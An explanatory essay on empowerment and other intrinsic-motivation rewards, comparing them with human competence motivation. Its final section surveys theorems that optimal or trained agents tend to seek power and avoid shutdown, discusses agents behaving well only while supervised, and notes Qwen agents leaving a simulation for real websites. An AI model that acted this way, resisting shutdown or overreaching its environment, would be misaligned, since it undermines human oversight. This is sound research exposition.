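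If training with a perplexity bonus gave a model a desire, the most literal candidate would be a desire to write what it would not usually write. For the semantic distance bonus, it would be a desire for correct answers unlike earlier ones, and for Gao and colleagues' bonus, a desire for unfamiliar wrong answers. None of these is a desire to know the answer to a question. The disagreement bonus comes closer, because a model could satisfy the corresponding desire only by producing answers whose success is uncertain, but it would still be seeking uncertainty rather than trying to resolve it.

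The game-playing agents' policies never received the prediction error that determined their bonus. A language model computes the probabilities of its next tokens, so its policy already contains the information behind a perplexity bonus. This makes it easier for the model to learn to seek unlikely words because they are unlikely, though computing a probability is not the same as representing one's own uncertainty.

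An agent that works in language can also receive a bonus tied to its uncertainty about its environment, not about its own phrasing. Amayuelas and colleagues cite WorldLLM, a system that writes hypotheses about how its environment responds and revises them as results come in. It chooses actions using rewards based on how well these hypotheses predict what happens. They report that prediction error worked best as the reward and that learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. In an environment with enough randomness, rewarding prediction error would bring back the noisy-television problem.

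## How empowerment works

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do next, whereas surprise, novelty and learning progress depend on what has already happened to it. Empowerment can therefore be high even in a place where the agent has nothing left to see or learn. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out how it would affect their lives. Most would also rather be rich than poor, and free than imprisoned. Salge and colleagues suggest that the preferred option in each case leaves a person better prepared because it lets them do more things.

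Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, in an earlier paper also called *Empowerment*. They were looking for one quantity that would be useful to any creature. Sugar is good for a bacterium, high status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and all three let their owner do more. Players of the board game Othello had likewise found that, other things being equal, it helps to have many moves available.

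A hundred actions that all have the same result give an agent no control, so counting actions is not enough to measure empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues also leave out effects that the agent can't perceive. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but only a neurosurgeon ever perceives the result, this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

### Actions as messages

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent as sending messages to itself. It sends a message by acting and receives it later through its sensors. The message gets through to the extent that the agent's action can be inferred from the later observation.

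The calculation starts from entropy, or average unpredictability, written H. The *mutual information* between two things is the amount by which knowing one reduces the entropy of the other:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is the action, S′ is the later state or observation, and H(S′ | A) is the entropy of S′ that remains once the action is known. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes mutual information as combining variety with controllability. Mutual information is high when many outcomes occur and the agent's choice of action determines which one occurs.

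Mutual information also depends on how often the agent takes each action. Someone who never touches a light switch sends no message with it. The *channel capacity* removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information that any mixture of actions could produce, and empowerment is defined as this capacity:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

The term p(a) is the probability of each action. A person who leaves the switch alone all evening still has the 1 bit of empowerment it provides, because the formula measures the options available, whether or not they are used. In *n*-step empowerment, A is a sequence of *n* actions and S′ is what the agent observes at the end.

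### A corner and a remote control

Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, and always sees its position. In the open, its five actions lead to five different cells, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put, so there are only three outcomes and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. Over five steps in the open, the agent can reach 61 cells, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

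In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put a box on such a grid. A fixed box lowered five-step empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits, because it blocked some of the paths. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could also choose where the box ended up. But if the agent couldn't see the box, being able to push it made no difference.

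Now suppose that an agent has a remote control with one button, which switches a television to one of 256 channels at random. Each press gives the agent an average of 8 bits of surprisal, and a surprise bonus would keep it pressing. To find the mutual information, suppose the agent presses the button half the time and otherwise leaves the television on its current channel. The entropy of the resulting picture is about 4.98 bits. Knowing the action leaves 8 bits of uncertainty if the agent pressed and none if it didn't, which averages 4. The difference is 0.98 bits, and no other mixture of pressing and not pressing does noticeably better. (It falls just short of 1 bit because a press occasionally lands on the channel that was already showing.)

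The random remote therefore gives the agent slightly less empowerment than a light switch. A remote with a separate button for each of the 256 channels would give it 8 bits, even though an agent that knew what each button did would never be surprised.

Noise can also reduce empowerment. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent's empowerment falls when it interacts with another agent whose actions it can't accurately predict. Agents that maximised empowerment therefore avoided collisions, although their objective didn't explicitly include avoiding them.

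An agent estimates its empowerment from its own model of the world. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that a place may look noisy only because the agent hasn't explored it enough. A curious agent would have a reason to go there and improve its model, whereas an agent that maximises empowerment would tend to stay away. This mistake is almost the opposite of the noisy-TV problem, in which a curious agent is drawn to noise it can't learn to predict.

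### Computing empowerment

In a small world, a program can calculate empowerment exactly. If outcomes are certain, it tries every sequence of actions and counts the different outcomes. If outcomes are uncertain, it can use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts by giving every action the same probability. The algorithm then compares each action's outcomes with the average over all actions and shifts probability towards the actions whose outcomes differ most from that average. It repeats these steps until the result stops changing much.

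The number of possible action sequences soon becomes too large to test them all. Twelve actions over fifteen steps give about 15 quadrillion. Salge and colleagues instead tried 1,000 random sequences and counted the places they led to. This undercounts places that are hard to reach by chance, so the agent favours positions from which many different routes lead to each place. They think this may be an advantage, since blocking one route then matters less.

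For large or continuous worlds, Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende proposed a variational estimate in 2015, meaning one that replaces an unknown probability with a learned approximation. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a one-step version. Like Pathak and colleagues' method, it trains an inverse model to guess an action from the states before and after it, but the model's success is itself the reward:

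reward = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

Here q(a | s, s′) is the probability that the inverse model gives to the action taken, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave it beforehand. Suppose an agent chooses among four moves with equal probability. In the open, a good inverse model can identify the move from the two positions, so the reward is 0 − (−2) = 2 bits. If walls block all four moves, the best the model can do is give each a probability of 0.25, and the reward is zero.

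On average, this reward is never higher than the agent's true empowerment. It can be lower because the inverse model is inaccurate or because the policy neglects some of the agent's options. For example, an agent with four possible moves in an open space has 2 bits of empowerment, but it gets no reward if it always goes left. Training on this reward therefore encourages an agent to take varied actions with distinguishable results, which is different from valuing options that it may never use.

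### Learning skills

Skill discovery applies the same idea to whole patterns of behaviour. A well-known method is *Diversity Is All You Need*, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues presented in 2019. At the start of each episode, the program picks a number at random, say from 1 to 8, and gives it to the policy. A second network sees the states that the agent visits and tries to guess the number. The policy's reward is high when the guess is good:

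reward = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

The number is *z*, and p(z) is 1/8 in this example. If the second network assigns probability 1 to the right number, the reward is 0 − (−3) = 3 bits. To get this reward, the policy has to do something recognisably different for each number, such as going to a different part of the room. Another program can use each of these behaviours as a skill.

This reward is also an estimate of mutual information, with skills in place of single actions. Klyubin and colleagues measure the options that an agent's body and surroundings already provide, while skill discovery trains the agent to produce different results. The reward doesn't require those results to be useful, so eight slightly different ways of standing still would satisfy it if the second network could tell them apart.

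### Pendulums, staircases and lava

An agent usually maximises empowerment by estimating, at each step, the empowerment of every state it could move to, then moving to the one where it is highest. In a ten-by-ten maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that ten-step empowerment tended to be highest in cells with short average routes to the rest of the maze, so an agent that moves this way tends to head towards central places.

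Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* that the rule can also balance an inverted pendulum, using a controller that received no reward for keeping it upright. They proved that, when actions are small, empowerment depends on how sensitive the system's later states are to those actions. Near the upright position, slightly different pushes soon lead to very different positions, so even a weak controller has many outcomes to choose from. Their controller has to keep correcting the pendulum to preserve this sensitivity.

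Salge and colleagues placed agents in a small world of earth blocks, which the agents could pick up, put down or destroy. Each agent counted the locations it might reach in fifteen steps and acted to increase that number. An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down and then built something like a staircase. A flying agent removed blocks because they only got in its way. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it couldn't have got out of a hole after digging it. Its estimate still included the places it could reach by digging, even though digging would have left it with fewer places to go.

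In another test, a stream of lava cut the climbing agent off from most of its world. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed without touching the lava. Nobody had given it a penalty for dying, but a dead agent's actions all have the same result, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero.

Salge and colleagues point out that the agent looked only for the next state with the highest empowerment, though an observer might think it wanted to reach the other side and built the bridge as a means. Picking up the block already raised the agent's empowerment by making it able to cross, since some of the fifteen-step sequences now included putting the block down and crossing. The agent did consider being on the other side, but it crossed only when its estimate of empowerment was higher there.

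The action theory and Schroeder's theory disagree about this agent, as they do about a trained agent that no longer learns. It used empowerment to choose actions based on where they lead, but not to learn, because Salge and colleagues gave it a model of the world in advance.

### Where the measure goes wrong

The results depend on how far ahead the agent looks. If it looks one step ahead, it gets 2.32 bits in the middle of any open space, whether or not the room has an exit. If it looks far enough ahead to reach all 100 cells of the maze from anywhere, every cell gets log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. An agent can also get stuck if every neighbouring state is slightly worse than its current one, even if a much better state is a few steps away. In one of Salge and colleagues' tests, lava spread from a corner and would eventually have covered the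 ground, but it hardly affected the agent's behaviour at first because it had cut off only a few locations.

Empowerment also treats all distinguishable outcomes as equally worth having. Ten light switches that do nothing useful can form 1,024 patterns, which gives 10 bits to an agent with time to set them all, while a switch that starts the only water pump gives 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues similarly accept that if an animal living in darkness can make a flash of light and see it, empowerment favours keeping both the flash and the eyes, whether or not they are useful. A designer can restrict which observations count, as Salge and colleagues did by comparing only the agent's locations. But then the designer is deciding which options matter, which a universal measure was meant to avoid.

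An empowerment-maximising agent may do very little once it has many options. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) tested one in a world with four rooms, where moving used energy and each room contained food. It stayed in the middle of a room, went to the food when its energy was low, and then returned. In another test, with a pole balanced on a cart, it kept the pole nearly upright with little variation. The researchers' own agent, designed to vary its actions as much as possible over the long run, entered all four rooms and kept the pole swinging.

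Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues were arguing for a rival principle, which they compared with an agent that moved greedily to the highest nearby empowerment. An agent that maximized its total expected empowerment over a long future might leave one good place for a better one. But the passivity extends beyond their version. Salge and colleagues say in their introduction that empowerment is not designed to produce exploration. An agent that has high empowerment but knows little about its surroundings has no reason to look around, so they regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

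The agent's trips for food fit the pattern of an appetite, but its preference for the middle of the room doesn't. Food was valuable because the agent needed energy to move, and the need returned as the energy ran out. Standing in the middle doesn't use up the options there, so an empowered agent can keep getting the same value from a familiar room, whereas an agent with a count bonus eventually gets little from it.

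The last problem is that, according to Tiomkin and colleagues, there is no known efficient way to estimate empowerment for arbitrary dynamical systems. Their own method assumes that the agent's actions are small, so that their effects can be treated as roughly proportional to the actions.

### Measuring language-model agents

Language-model agents act by writing text, and the same situation can be described in many ways. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed a method for measuring empowerment in this setting. They used it to evaluate agents and didn't train any agent to increase its empowerment.

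The program turns observations and actions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for different descriptions of the same state. It then learns to score how well a later observation fits the current one, first without the action and then with it. The average difference between the two scores is the estimate of empowerment. For example, if entering a password raises the probability of later seeing an administrator's page from 0.25 to 0.5, that outcome contributes log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit.

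Song and colleagues call the result *effective* empowerment, because it depends on the actions the model actually takes. A model that always did the same thing in a given situation would score zero there, even if it had many options. In their tests, the agents had many different goals, so they had reasons to act differently in the same situation.

On grid puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with direct calculations. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered rewards and reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers then tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and a Qwen model on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of the four areas, models with higher effective empowerment generally earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94.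 The shopping tasks showed no such relation, perhaps because they depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page.

High empowerment scores sometimes had little to do with competence. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen scored well partly because 40 percent of its runs left the simulation for real websites, where it could visit many pages unrelated to its task. In a customer-service test for an airline, three Qwen models scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, from smallest to largest. The larger models also earned more reward, though with only three models the orders could match by chance. In a retail version, where all three nearly always failed, the order of the scores was reversed because the smaller models made up invalid commands and got a variety of error messages, which the program counted as different effects of their actions.

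Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could identify moments when an agent gains access to more of its environment. They changed the shop's administration site so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could log in. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094 bits. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure shows that the estimates have some error. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which is understandable because a username gives no access without the password.

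## Human competence motivation compared with empowerment

Empowerment gives an agent a reason to keep control of its surroundings even when it has no particular use for that control. Psychologists described something similar in people and animals long before there was a formula for it. In a 1901 treatise on play, which Barto quotes, Karl Groos wrote that we demand "to be ourselves the producers of effects". In 1942 Ives Hendrick proposed an "instinct to master". The best-known account is Robert White's theory of competence, which addresses a similar subject to empowerment but attributes a different goal to the creature.

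### A motive to have effects

White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, rejected the idea that play and manipulation are drives like hunger, and saw no need for a separate motive behind each kind of play. A toddler who shakes a rattle, bangs a spoon and pulls the cat's tail is doing much the same thing each time. White grouped such behaviour under competence, by which he meant the ability to interact effectively with the environment, and called the motive behind it *effectance*.

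On White's theory, the toddler has an urge to produce effects, and a feeling of efficacy satisfies it. She bangs the spoon just to make noise. Competence is the biological result, because years of such play leave her able to use tools, though she never aimed at this. The urge is mostly active in the waking time between what White called episodes of "homeostatic crisis", such as hunger.

Part of the evidence for this argument came from Harlow's monkeys, which worked at puzzles without being fed for it. In a 1950 experiment, they learned to open a complicated latch without mistakes, and Harlow and two colleagues inferred a "strong and persistent manipulation drive", the kind of label White wanted to replace. The result rules out food as the reward, but the monkeys could have been motivated by the effect of opening the latch or by learning how it worked. Watching what a monkey does after it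 has mastered the latch could separate these explanations, because only the effect could still reward it.

### Competence and autonomy

*Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) describes three experiments that the psychologist Edward Deci published in 1971. The experiments introduced a behavioural measure of intrinsic motivation and suggested that an external reward undermines this motivation when people feel controlled by it, for instance when they feel someone is buying them with money.

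Deci and Richard Ryan later developed self-determination theory. In *Self-determination theory and the facilitation of intrinsic motivation, social development, and well-being*, they propose that people have innate needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (close ties with others). Satisfying these needs improves motivation and mental health, and thwarting them reduces motivation and well-being.

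The usual way of combining rewards doesn't reproduce Deci's finding. If a designer adds points for a task to an agent's intrinsic bonus, the bonus for any given event stays the same and the agent has more to gain. Empowerment wouldn't reflect the loss of intrinsic motivation either. Someone who starts getting paid to do puzzles has more options, because they can still do everything they could do before and can now earn money as well. But they may have less autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense, which depends on whether they feel that what they do is their own choice.

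### Learned helplessness

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recount in *From helplessness to controllability* that research on the loss of control began by accident. Dogs that had received 64 shocks, each paired with a tone, later failed to escape shocks in a different box, although they only had to jump over a low barrier.

In 1967 Seligman and Maier tested whether a lack of control over shocks caused dogs to later fail to learn to escape them. One group of dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received shocks at the same times and for the same durations as a partner in the first, but could do nothing to end them. A third group received no shocks. Only the second group later failed to learn to escape. The first two groups had received identical shocks, so the shocks alone couldn't explain the difference.

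Seligman and Maier's explanation compared the probability that the shock ends if the animal performs some action with the probability that it ends if the animal doesn't. An animal has control when these differ. Seligman and Maier thought that when the probabilities are equal for every action, the animal learns that nothing it does matters and stops trying. Empowerment measures the same difference in bits. The choice to press the panel or not can carry 1 bit of information about whether the shock ends if pressing always ends it and not pressing never does, but carries none if the shock is equally likely to end either way. Salge and colleagues list learned helplessness among the psychological ideas that motivate their measure.

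Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, concluded that their original theory "got it backwards". They now think passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged aversive events, produced by serotonin-releasing neurons in the brainstem, and that animals learn that they have control. Circuits in the prefrontal cortex detect control and inhibit the brainstem neurons, and the learning also changes how the cortex responds to later shocks. This fits an early finding that dogs didn't become passive after inescapable shocks if they had first experienced escapable ones. Something similar may happen in people. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, participants made fewer attempts to avoid an unpleasant cue after repeated exposure to cues they couldn't control, and recovered when a new situation gave them control.

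In the revised account, control matters to animals, but in a narrower way than empowerment would suggest. Baratta and colleagues note that rats that can control their shocks lose as much of their preference for sugar water as rats that can't, and their stress hormones rise just as much. Control therefore affects particular brain circuits rather than making the whole experience less bad. The experiments also don't show that animals want control for its own sake, since a dog has an obvious reason to press a panel that stops a shock. Because the dogs had to use their control to end the shocks, we also can't tell whether control they never used would have protected them.

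### Three puzzle boxes

Suppose a monkey has three puzzle boxes. It always opens the first and never opens the third. It opens the second on half of its attempts, up from a fifth last week. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat an attempt as one action and a failure as bad luck:

| Box | Success rate last week | Success rate now | Empowerment | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 100% | 1 bit | 0 |
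| Moderate | 20% | 50% | 0.32 bits | 0.3 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 bits | 0 |

An agent that maximises empowerment would choose the easy box, and could then leave it shut, since unused options count in full. Effectance requires the monkey to open something. (Estimates of empowerment that reward an agent for taking varied actions with distinguishable results come closer to effectance here, because the agent has to act to earn them.)

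Empowerment also doesn't directly reward getting better at anything. A beginner and a concert pianist at the same piano can each press any of 88 keys and hear the note, so both have log₂ 88, or 6.46 bits, of one-step empowerment, however well they play. If the beginner didn't yet know which key makes which note, her own estimate of her empowerment would rise as she learned, but it would reach the maximum long before she could play a tune.

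Many psychologists would expect the monkey to prefer the moderate box. Barto describes a 1957 experiment in which Dember, Earl and Paradise put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. The vertical stripes made a more varied pattern to a running rat. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes often switched to the vertical ones, but rats that first preferred the vertical stripes rarely switched. Dember and Earl concluded that animals like stimuli slightly more complex than they are used to, and that experience keeps raising this level. The rats only had to look at the stripes, so the study is more about complexity than difficulty, but theories of challenge make the same prediction about skills. An agent that maximises empowerment has no such preference for moderate difficulty and would always choose the easy box.

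The remaining difference is that human competence motivation involves a feeling of efficacy. Salge and colleagues cite research in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. Human feelings may therefore follow something like empowerment, but an agent's computing empowerment is no reason to think it feels anything. On the theory that desire is a disposition to pleasure, effectance easily counts as a desire, whereas a drive for empowerment would need separate evidence that the agent has feelings.

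### Progress at self-set goals

The last column of the table suggests that a reward for learning progress would match human competence motivation better than empowerment does. In *Intrinsically motivated machines*, Kaplan and Oudeyer call the situations where their curious robot's predictions improve "progress niches". A niche depends on the robot's body, its surroundings and what it has already learned, and it disappears as the robot masters it. By contrast, a central position in a maze gives an agent the same empowerment on every visit.

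Their reward is for predicting well, and a robot might become very good at predicting how its arm will flail without becoming able to pick anything up. Oudeyer and colleagues have also worked on agents that set themselves goals, such as reaching a particular spot, and earn a reward for getting better at achieving them. In its simplest form:

competence progress = recent success rate − earlier success rate

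This reward matches White's theory in two ways that empowerment doesn't. The agent has to try things, because an untried goal has no success rate, and it earns the reward by gaining skill. As with learning progress, the agent comes to prefer moderate challenges without that preference being built in, since success rates don't rise on the easy box or the impossible one.

A reward for progress at self-set goals stops when improvement stops, but people go on enjoying what they can already do. A pianist, for example, still enjoys playing pieces she mastered years ago. The agent's goals can also be trivial. If it learns to touch a table at one spot, then at another a centimetre away, it can keep earning rewards without learning anything a person would call a new skill. Even so, this reward resembles a wish to become competent more closely than empowerment does.

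### A crafting game with 29,493 players

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Brändle, Stocks and colleagues looked for empowerment in how 29,493 people played *Little Alchemy 2*. The players made more than four million attempts to combine elements. The game has 720 elements and gives no external reward. Players start with water, fire, earth and air. The average player tried 158 combinations and ended with 51 elements.

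Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of different new elements it can help to make. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one. This measure counts future possibilities, whereas Klyubin and colleagues proposed channel capacity. Since players don't know the full list of combinations, the researchers used neural networks to approximate what people might expect from each pair. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random one the same player could have chosen. A rival measure, uncertainty, was higher for elements that the player had used less often.

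They also ran two smaller experiments with shared underlying rules. *Tiny Alchemy* kept the meaningful names and pictures, while *Tiny Pixels* replaced them with nonsense words and scrambled images. In the table, a positive coefficient means that players tended to choose combinations with more of that quantity:

| Game | Players | Empowerment coefficient | Uncertainty coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
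| *Little Alchemy 2* | 29,493 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| *Tiny Alchemy* | 97 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| *Tiny Pixels* | 98 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

Much of the first result may reflect a simple wish to succeed, because a combination that produces nothing can't be empowering. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. It was 0.12 in another analysis that controlled for the predicted chance of success. Both coefficients are small, though clearly above zero in a sample this large. A tendency to reuse recent elements had a much larger coefficient, 1.76, partly because unsuccessful elements stay in the play area.

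Players were also more likely to continue after making elements with many uses (0.41) and less likely to continue after successes as such (−0.31). This is the best evidence in the study that possibilities themselves kept people playing. But someone who wants to see as many new elements as possible also has a good reason to make "human" first. That player wants empowering elements as a means to novelty. *Tiny Pixels* doesn't settle the matter, because people who can't tell which elements have many uses can't pursue them, however much they want to. Players in both smaller experiments also earned money for new elements.

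### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) used *Crafter*, a game like *Minecraft* in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. They analysed how 26 children aged eight and over and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes without being given a goal or a score. For comparison, they trained agents 13 times on each of three rewards: one for novelty, one for visiting varied states, and one for staying alive and unlocking the game's achievements. A fourth kind of agent acted at random.

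The researchers scored exploration mainly by the share of achievements a player unlocked, such as making a particular tool, and computed three quantities from each player's history. *Entropy* measured how varied the visited states were. *Information gain* was higher for actions the player had rarely tried in a given state. *Empowerment* was the sum of the channel capacities of all states, estimated from the results the player had seen.

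Entropy and empowerment correlated significantly and positively with the achievement scores in both children and adults, but information gain did not. Entropy rose fast and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be a better guide early in exploration and control a better guide later.

We would expect some correlation with empowerment because of how it was measured. The program treated untried actions as having unpredictable results, so a player's total grew as they discovered what their actions did. A state also included what the player was carrying, so anyone who made more tools would tend to pass through more states and see more reliable effects, whatever they wanted from the game. This total is closer to accumulated know-how than to the value of being in a good position, which makes it more like White's competence than ordinary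 empowerment is. Similarly, the low correlation for information gain may be weak evidence about curiosity, because a player could score highly by trying useless actions everywhere.

Adults explored better than the agents with intrinsic rewards, but none of the agents had a reward for empowerment, so the study doesn't show how an agent with that reward would play. Many of the people also had relevant knowledge because 77 percent of the children and 54 percent of the adults had played *Minecraft*.

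The children's talk is slight evidence for self-set goals. Ten children talked to themselves enough for their speech to be analysed. Those who stated goals more often, such as getting some stone, also unlocked more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.8). The proportion of their talk that was questions showed no such relation. Lidayan and colleagues call the goal result preliminary, and a child who is doing well may simply have more goals to talk about.

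A more direct test of motive would let new players choose to start *Crafter* with a complete set of tools or with none. The tools immediately give a player more options, so a player who wants only empowerment should take them. A player who turns them down in order to learn to make them wants something that empowerment doesn't measure. Taking the tools would be harder to interpret, because a player might want them for the more difficult challenges they make possible.

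## Would a reward for control produce power-seeking?

A *Crafter* player who gets a complete set of tools at the start may like having options or may need the tools for something else. Similarly, an agent might seek power because training rewarded it for control and it now wants control for its own sake, or because control would help it reach another goal. Both motives can lead to the same behaviour for a long time, but different things would make the agent stop.

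### Power as a means

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some things help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses the usual examples: staying switched on, which a robot needs whether it is fetching coffee or making paperclips, and having resources, information and open options. Tarsney suggests that many of these, if not all, are kinds of power. An agent could therefore seek power without any bonus for control, provided it has a goal and is good at choosing the means to it.

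Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the return that the best policy for reward function R would get starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front converts a sum over time into roughly a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can only stay where it is has a power of 1/2, and one that can settle in the best of three places has a power of 3/4.

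Turner and colleagues' main theorem compares the versions of a reward function made by shuffling its rewards among states. Suppose Pac-Man dies at once if he goes left, but can still reach thousands of other end states if he goes right. If a reward function makes immediate death the best outcome, swapping death's reward with that of another end state makes survival best. Going right is therefore best under at least as many versions as going left. They conclude that optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid being shut down.

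The theorem assumes a finite environment in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. It also assumes that the agent observes its environment completely and follows an optimal policy. The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. The theorem counts every version of a reward function equally, whereas engineers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they have not proved that superintelligent systems would seek power.

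The best action also doesn't always bring the most power. In one of their examples, an agent that goes north can settle in any of three places, but one that goes north-east can reach only two of them. With random rewards, going north gives a power of 3/4 and going north-east gives 2/3. But north-east is the better choice for two-thirds of the reward functions, because going north is a detour to the two places that both routes reach.

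### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so it isn't obvious that the theorem applies to them. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that agents needn't be optimal, as long as changing the reward can redirect them. Suppose Pac-Man gets 10 for dying, 5 for reaching a cherry and 0 for reaching an apple, so he chooses to die. If we swap death's value with either fruit's, he chooses that fruit instead, so two assignments lead to survival for each one that leads to death. The same counting works for any decision procedure that responds to such swaps, even if it makes mistakes, but not for a program that always goes left.

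Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider which goals an agent might have learned. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that reached it may have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level. Suppose a trained agent faces a situation unlike any in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Swapping the rewards of states it has never visited would not change what it did in training, so all the resulting goals are compatible with its past behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar prove that if the agent can reach *n* other states and keep returning to them, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, or at least 90 percent if there are nine such states.

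The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones, and that the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. It also assumes that no reward is negative. This matters because an agent that lost a point for every step it stayed on would have a reason to shut down. Random choice is a doubtful assumption for an agent with a control bonus, since training on that bonus presumably makes a desire for control more likely than a random draw would.

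*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the stronger claim that training would reinforce the goals behind power-seeking. An agent with such goals would earn high rewards by behaving well while it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. Unlike the counting arguments, this claim assumes that the agent already understands how it is supervised.

Tarsney reports that two philosophers have recently challenged the case for convergence. Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doesn't think power-seeking is one of them, and Thorstad argues that the formal results don't support worries about catastrophe. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but it may not help us predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals.

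For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A safe option lets an agent choose between two of them. A gamble gives it an even chance of choosing among all ten, and otherwise leaves it with one at random. If only one outcome would satisfy the agent, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, the safe option succeeds 20 percent of the time and the gamble 55 percent. If nine of the ten would satisfy it, the safe option always succeeds and the gamble succeeds 95 percent of the time. Tarsney expects power-seeking to be easier to predict in agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. This makes sense because an agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well as one with fewer options, whatever its goal.

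### A fork and four rooms

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. One door leads to room A, and the other leads to a lobby with doors to rooms B, C and D. Every door locks behind the agent, but it can wait at the fork or in the lobby for as long as it likes. Only the four rooms carry rewards, which are random numbers between 0 and 1. Ignoring discounting, the two measures compare as follows:

| Place | Power | One-step empowerment | Two-step empowerment |
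|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0.80 | 1.58 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Lobby | 0.75 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Any of the four rooms | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An agent that wants to be in room A goes in and gives up all its other options, while one that wants to be in room B enters the lobby only to get there. The lobby is the right choice for three out of four goals, which is the kind of tendency Turner and colleagues describe.

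An agent that always moves to the place with the highest one-step empowerment goes to the lobby and stays there. If it looks two steps ahead, it stays at the fork. (Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for depending on an arbitrary number of steps.) Either way, it holds on to options that the other agents would use, and it never enters a room because doing so would leave it with no options.

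More options would always increase an agent's empowerment, since each doubling of the possible outcomes adds 1 bit, whether from two to four or from 1,000 to 2,000. But the agent need not keep expanding its options. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' empowered agent mostly stood in the middle of a room, because nothing nearby offered more options.

An agent with a goal other than control can stop seeking power once that goal is secure, but some goals are never secure. A paperclip maximiser, for example, can always use more metal. Even an agent that only wants to be in room A, and is already there, may want a lock if someone might remove the agent. If the lock cuts the chance of removal from 10 percent to 1 percent, it is worth up to 9 percent of the value of staying. Such an agent stops seeking power only when getting more would set back its goal more than the extra power would help.

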